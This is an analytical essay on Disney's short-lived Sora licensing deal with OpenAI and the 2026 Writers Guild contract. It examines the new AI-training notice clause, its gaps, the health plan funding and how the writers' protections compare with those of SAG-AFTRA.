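On 11 December 2025, Disney (2025) announced a three-year licensing agreement with OpenAI. Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would be able to type a request and get a short video featuring any of more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. The license also covered costumes, props, vehicles and settings, as well as still images made in ChatGPT. Disney planned to stream a selection of the videos on Disney+. It would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI, receive warrants to buy more shares, and become a major OpenAI customer.

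The licensed characters were all animated, masked or creatures, such as Simba, Darth Vader and Groot, and the license excluded performers' likenesses and voices. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, met with Disney and OpenAI about the terms, and leaving out recognizable live-action actors was a key demand of the union, according to TheWrap's *Unions Raise Flag on Disney-OpenAI Deal’s Infringement Concerns*.

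It isn't clear what Disney was being paid. Its chief executive, Bob Iger, said on CNBC that "there's a license fee associated with it", according to TheWrap's *Bob Iger Insists $1 Billion OpenAI Deal Is Not a Threat*. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the deal as entirely in stock warrants, with no cash fee. Both accounts could be right if the warrants were the fee. A union that wanted a percentage would first have had to argue about what the warrants were worth.

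Disney's announcement of its agreement with OpenAI doesn't mention training. *Disney invests $1B in OpenAI, licenses 200 copyrighted characters*, from Piracy Monitor, cites a Variety report that the agreement did not let OpenAI train its models on Disney's property. A radio station, 92.9 The Wave, also described a ban on training, though it may have relied on the same reporting. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag saw the deal as partly about data. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that AI companies now need material that nobody else has, and that "OpenAI now has the Magic Kingdom". The law firm Bird Marella (2026) notes that the full terms were undisclosed.

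Variety's report is the better evidence because it concerns a specific term of the agreement, while Sag was describing a trend. The product could also have worked under a ban on training. If a model had already learned what Mickey Mouse looks like from pictures online, drawing him would require Disney's permission but not necessarily more pictures. Piracy Monitor guessed that the system would instead look up Disney's material whenever a user made a request, without changing the underlying model.

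The guild objected the same day. In a letter to members, *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (WGA East, 2025), the East branch's council and the West branch's board wrote that the agreement "appears to sanction" OpenAI's "theft of our work". Stutzman did not sign the letter. The guild's leaders believed that OpenAI had already trained on the studios' libraries without permission, and Disney was now offering to invest in the company. They contrasted this with the copyright complaint Disney had just sent Google.

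"Sanction" is a little strong, since a license to generate characters in future doesn't by itself forgive past copying. But Disney probably wouldn't have sued a partner it owned shares in, so in practice the effect might have been similar. The deal might also have helped the studios' lawsuits. Sag thought it was "very bad" for Midjourney, which Disney was suing, because it made licensing look like the responsible way for an AI company to behave.

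It was also unclear how much of the licensed material guild members had written. Much of Hollywood's animation writing falls outside the MBA, though guild members wrote many of the Marvel and Star Wars films. The guild's leaders said they would ask Disney how much the videos used members' work.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it was discontinuing Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership, Bloomberg reported. According to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026), the companies had never finalized the deal and no money had changed hands.

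### The guild asks for a share

The timing was awkward for the guild, which was in the middle of three weeks of contract talks led by Stutzman. August had used the Disney deal to explain what the guild wanted.

"Clearly, the companies own the copyrights on this material," August told The Hollywood Reporter, in an interview quoted in The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. Stutzman had conceded the same in 2023. But when studios earn money from things derived from writers' films and shows, the MBA gives the writers a share. August said there had to be "some payment for training and AI outputs based on our work", and that this was a new technology but "not a new concept".

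The guild has a long record of winning payments for the reuse of work its members don't own. Dividing the money would be harder with AI than with reruns. A rerun shows a particular episode with credited writers, while a chatbot's new sitcom scene may draw on thousands of scripts and can't be traced to any of them. A fixed payment for each script in the training set would avoid this problem, much as the film publication fee does, but it would pay writers only for training, not for outputs.

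August also tried to preempt the objection that it was too early. He told the Los Angeles Times that the guild would be skeptical, given how much DVDs and the internet had changed writers' pay, according to Davies in *'They're willing to fight.' WGA leaders brace for tough negotiations*.

In the talks, the AMPTP argued that studios had not seriously developed AI licensing into a source of revenue, citing the collapse of the Disney deal as an example, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. The guild's proposal stalled fairly quickly.

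The AMPTP had a point, because the best-known studio license had just collapsed without producing any revenue. But if the studios expected to earn nothing from licensing, promising writers a percentage would have cost them nothing. Their reluctance suggests that they thought the revenue might become worth having, or that they didn't want to accept that writers are owed money for training.

The guild's more urgent problem was its health plan, which was on pace to run out of reserves within three years, partly because fewer writers were working, according to TheWrap's *WGA's Crunched Health Plan Takes Center Stage*. The deal reached on 4 April put at least $321 million more into the plan over the contract's term, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The guild won an estimated $66 million when it last sought increases for the plan, in 2017. The new contract runs for four years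 instead of the usual three. The WGA told members that its committee had agreed to the longer term to get the health contributions.

The guild kept its 2023 AI terms and gained the notice clause. The screenwriter Marc Guggenheim told Low (2026), in *The WGA Deal’s ‘Cruelest Cut’*, that the guild had always relied on the threat of a strike and "obviously didn't have that this year". Members ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90 percent, according to the WGA (2026). The 2023 contract got 99 percent.

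Stutzman appears not to have publicly explained the outcome of the AI proposal. Her public comments before the talks were on other subjects. She told the Los Angeles Times that "there's money for a fair deal for writers", citing the $81 billion Paramount was prepared to spend on Warner Bros., and told The Hollywood Reporter she hoped the companies remembered the lesson of the 148-day strike. She was on the video call where the guild presented the deal to members on 11 April, but Low reports that the questions were largely about health care. August and his co-chair, Danielle Sanchez-Witzel, did most of the public explaining.

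### What triggers a notice

The notice clause is Article 72.G.2 in the memorandum published by the Writers Guild of America. A company has to notify the guild in writing when it grants a license that meets all of these conditions:

- The license goes to "a non-affiliated third party". A studio can share scripts with another company in its own corporate group without telling the guild.
- The studio gets compensation for it. The clause doesn't specify cash, so shares or warrants would probably count, but a free license would not.
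- The license is for using "literary material covered by this Agreement" to train a generative AI system.
- The system is "public-facing" and "commercially available". A private tool for a studio's own staff is neither.
- The purpose is "creating new outputs". A chatbot that can write scenes qualifies. Software that only searches or sorts scripts probably doesn't.

The word "train" is narrower than the reservation clause, which also covers uses that "inform" or otherwise develop an AI system. If a studio let a chatbot company store its scripts in a database and retrieve passages to answer users' questions, the reservation clause might well apply. But the studio could argue that it didn't have to notify the guild because no one had used the scripts to train anything.

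The term "literary material" could cause more trouble. In its summary for members, the WGA says the new terms apply when companies license writers' scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the clause doesn't mention produced projects. The difference matters because a company building a video generator would mostly want finished films and episodes, not screenplays. The guild could argue that a film contains its script, so licensing the film also licenses the script. A studio could answer that "literary material" covers only the writing. The guild's reading is sensible, but its summary presents that reading as settled, and the memorandum controls, as it did in 2023.

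The phrase "covered by this Agreement" allows a similar argument about older scripts. The guild would presumably say the clause applies to any license granted now, however old the script is. A studio that wanted to avoid giving notice could say that a 2012 pilot falls under the contract in force in 2012.

Even when the clause clearly applies, it gives the guild no control over the license. The duty to notify arises if the company "grants a license", so the guild may learn of the deal only after the studio has signed it. The clause sets no deadline for the notice and doesn't specify what it must contain.

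The guild can then ask for a meeting, which the company must attend, to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any". The guild's summary refers to "any remuneration for writers", but the contract doesn't include the words "for writers", so its phrase could also cover what the studio is earning. That would be useful for the guild to know before asking for a share. Under either reading, the studio doesn't have to pay writers anything. The meeting is also subject to confidentiality agreements, so the guild might learn the price of a license and be unable to tell the writers whose scripts were in it.

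### Four cases

If a studio trains its own model on its own scripts, it grants no license, so the notice clause doesn't apply, and the guild would have to raise the subject at one of its twice-yearly AI meetings with the company. In March 2026 August told The Hollywood Reporter that the studios were "not ingesting our scripts to generate materials to replace us", which doesn't rule out other kinds of training. The notice clause might not apply even if the studio hires an outside developer. Lionsgate's arrangement with Runway, for example, is for a tool to help the studio with its own work, so the tool wouldn't be public-facing even if the training material included scripts.

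The clause also doesn't cover a license to a sister company, no matter how much that company pays or how many people use its product. Amazon, for example, owns a film studio and also develops AI models. If Amazon MGM Studios licensed its scripts to Amazon's AI business for a public chatbot, the guild would have no right to notice, although the writers would face the same competition as if the studio had licensed the scripts to OpenAI.

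The clause works as intended when a studio sells an unrelated AI company the right to train a public chatbot on recent scripts. The studio must notify the guild, which can ask for a meeting. This duty covers the rewriter's work as well as the pilot writer's, because it applies to literary material whether or not its writer has separated rights. But only the pilot writer could then argue that the studio has sold a right it never owned. The rewriter would have to hope that the guild talks the studio into sharing the money.

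The Disney agreement, as announced, would probably not have required a notice under the clause the guild ended up with, although August used the deal to explain why writers needed payment. Disney was licensing characters, costumes and settings, not scripts, and the agreement reportedly ruled out training altogether. The deal did meet several of the clause's other conditions. Sora was open to the public and made new videos, and the warrants were arguably compensation. OpenAI was not a Disney affiliate, and the planned investment would hardly have made it one. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the investment was priced at a $500 billion valuation, so Disney's $1 billion would have bought about 0.2 percent of the company.

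### Actors and writers

SAG-AFTRA got more out of Disney's agreement with OpenAI than the Writers Guild did. SAG-AFTRA had talked to OpenAI for months about performers' consent, and the agreement as announced excluded performers' likenesses and voices. The Writers Guild had to ask Disney about the terms afterwards.

Part of the reason is legal. A studio usually owns everything in a script, but its copyright doesn't override actors' rights in their own faces and voices, so a company that wants to generate a recognizable actor has a good reason to deal with the actor or the union. When SAG-AFTRA resumed its own contract talks on 27 April 2026, consent and compensation for the digital use of performers were central to its position on AI. TheWrap considered the writers' existing protections "watertight" against recent advances in AI and thought the actors' were not, because synthetic performers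 such as Tilly Norwood had become a real possibility. That comparison is fair for AI-written scripts and AI-generated actors, but the writers' protections are not watertight on training, because their contract doesn't require consent for it.

### Was it a reasonable trade?

The best argument for the deal is that the guild got $280 million in exchange for a claim on revenue that didn't exist. A percentage of licenses that studios hadn't sold would be little help to a writer who loses health cover in 2027. The notice clause is also useful, because without it a studio could license a thousand scripts and the guild might learn about it from a newspaper, or never. Although the clause only promises a discussion, a studio that has just reported a profitable license will find it harder to repeat that there is no revenue to discuss.

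Even with the health money, a single writer who previously paid no monthly premium will pay $75 a month from 2027, and the annual earnings needed to qualify for coverage will rise that July from $46,759 to $53,773.

A weakness of the deal is that it gives the guild neither a right to refuse a license nor a minimum payment if one goes ahead. In *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, *The A.V. Club* was about right to say that licensing had become "slightly more onerous" for studios. Sending a letter and attending a meeting are small burdens compared with what an AI company might pay for a major studio's library.

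The length of the contract may be the larger concession. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel told TheWrap that he didn't expect another major licensing move until the studios' legal departments were "absolutely sure that they are on firm ground" on fair use. Courts could easily settle part of that question before May 2030. If they decide that AI companies need permission, studios could sign their most valuable licenses in 2027 or 2028, and the guild would have to ask for a share without being able to threaten a strike, as it usually does. If the courts side with the AI companies, the guild will have given up less than it seemed to in April 2026.

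The contract took effect on 2 May 2026. The notice clause does not require the studio or the guild to make a notice public, so a studio could have given one since then without most writers hearing of it.

In October 2026, the guild's East branch began offering members free use of Cloak, software that scrambles a document so that most AI models can't read it but people still can, according to Phillips in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*. The software is meant for the copies writers send to agents and potential buyers. It is unlikely to stop a studio from licensing a script it has bought, because the studio can ask for a clean copy.
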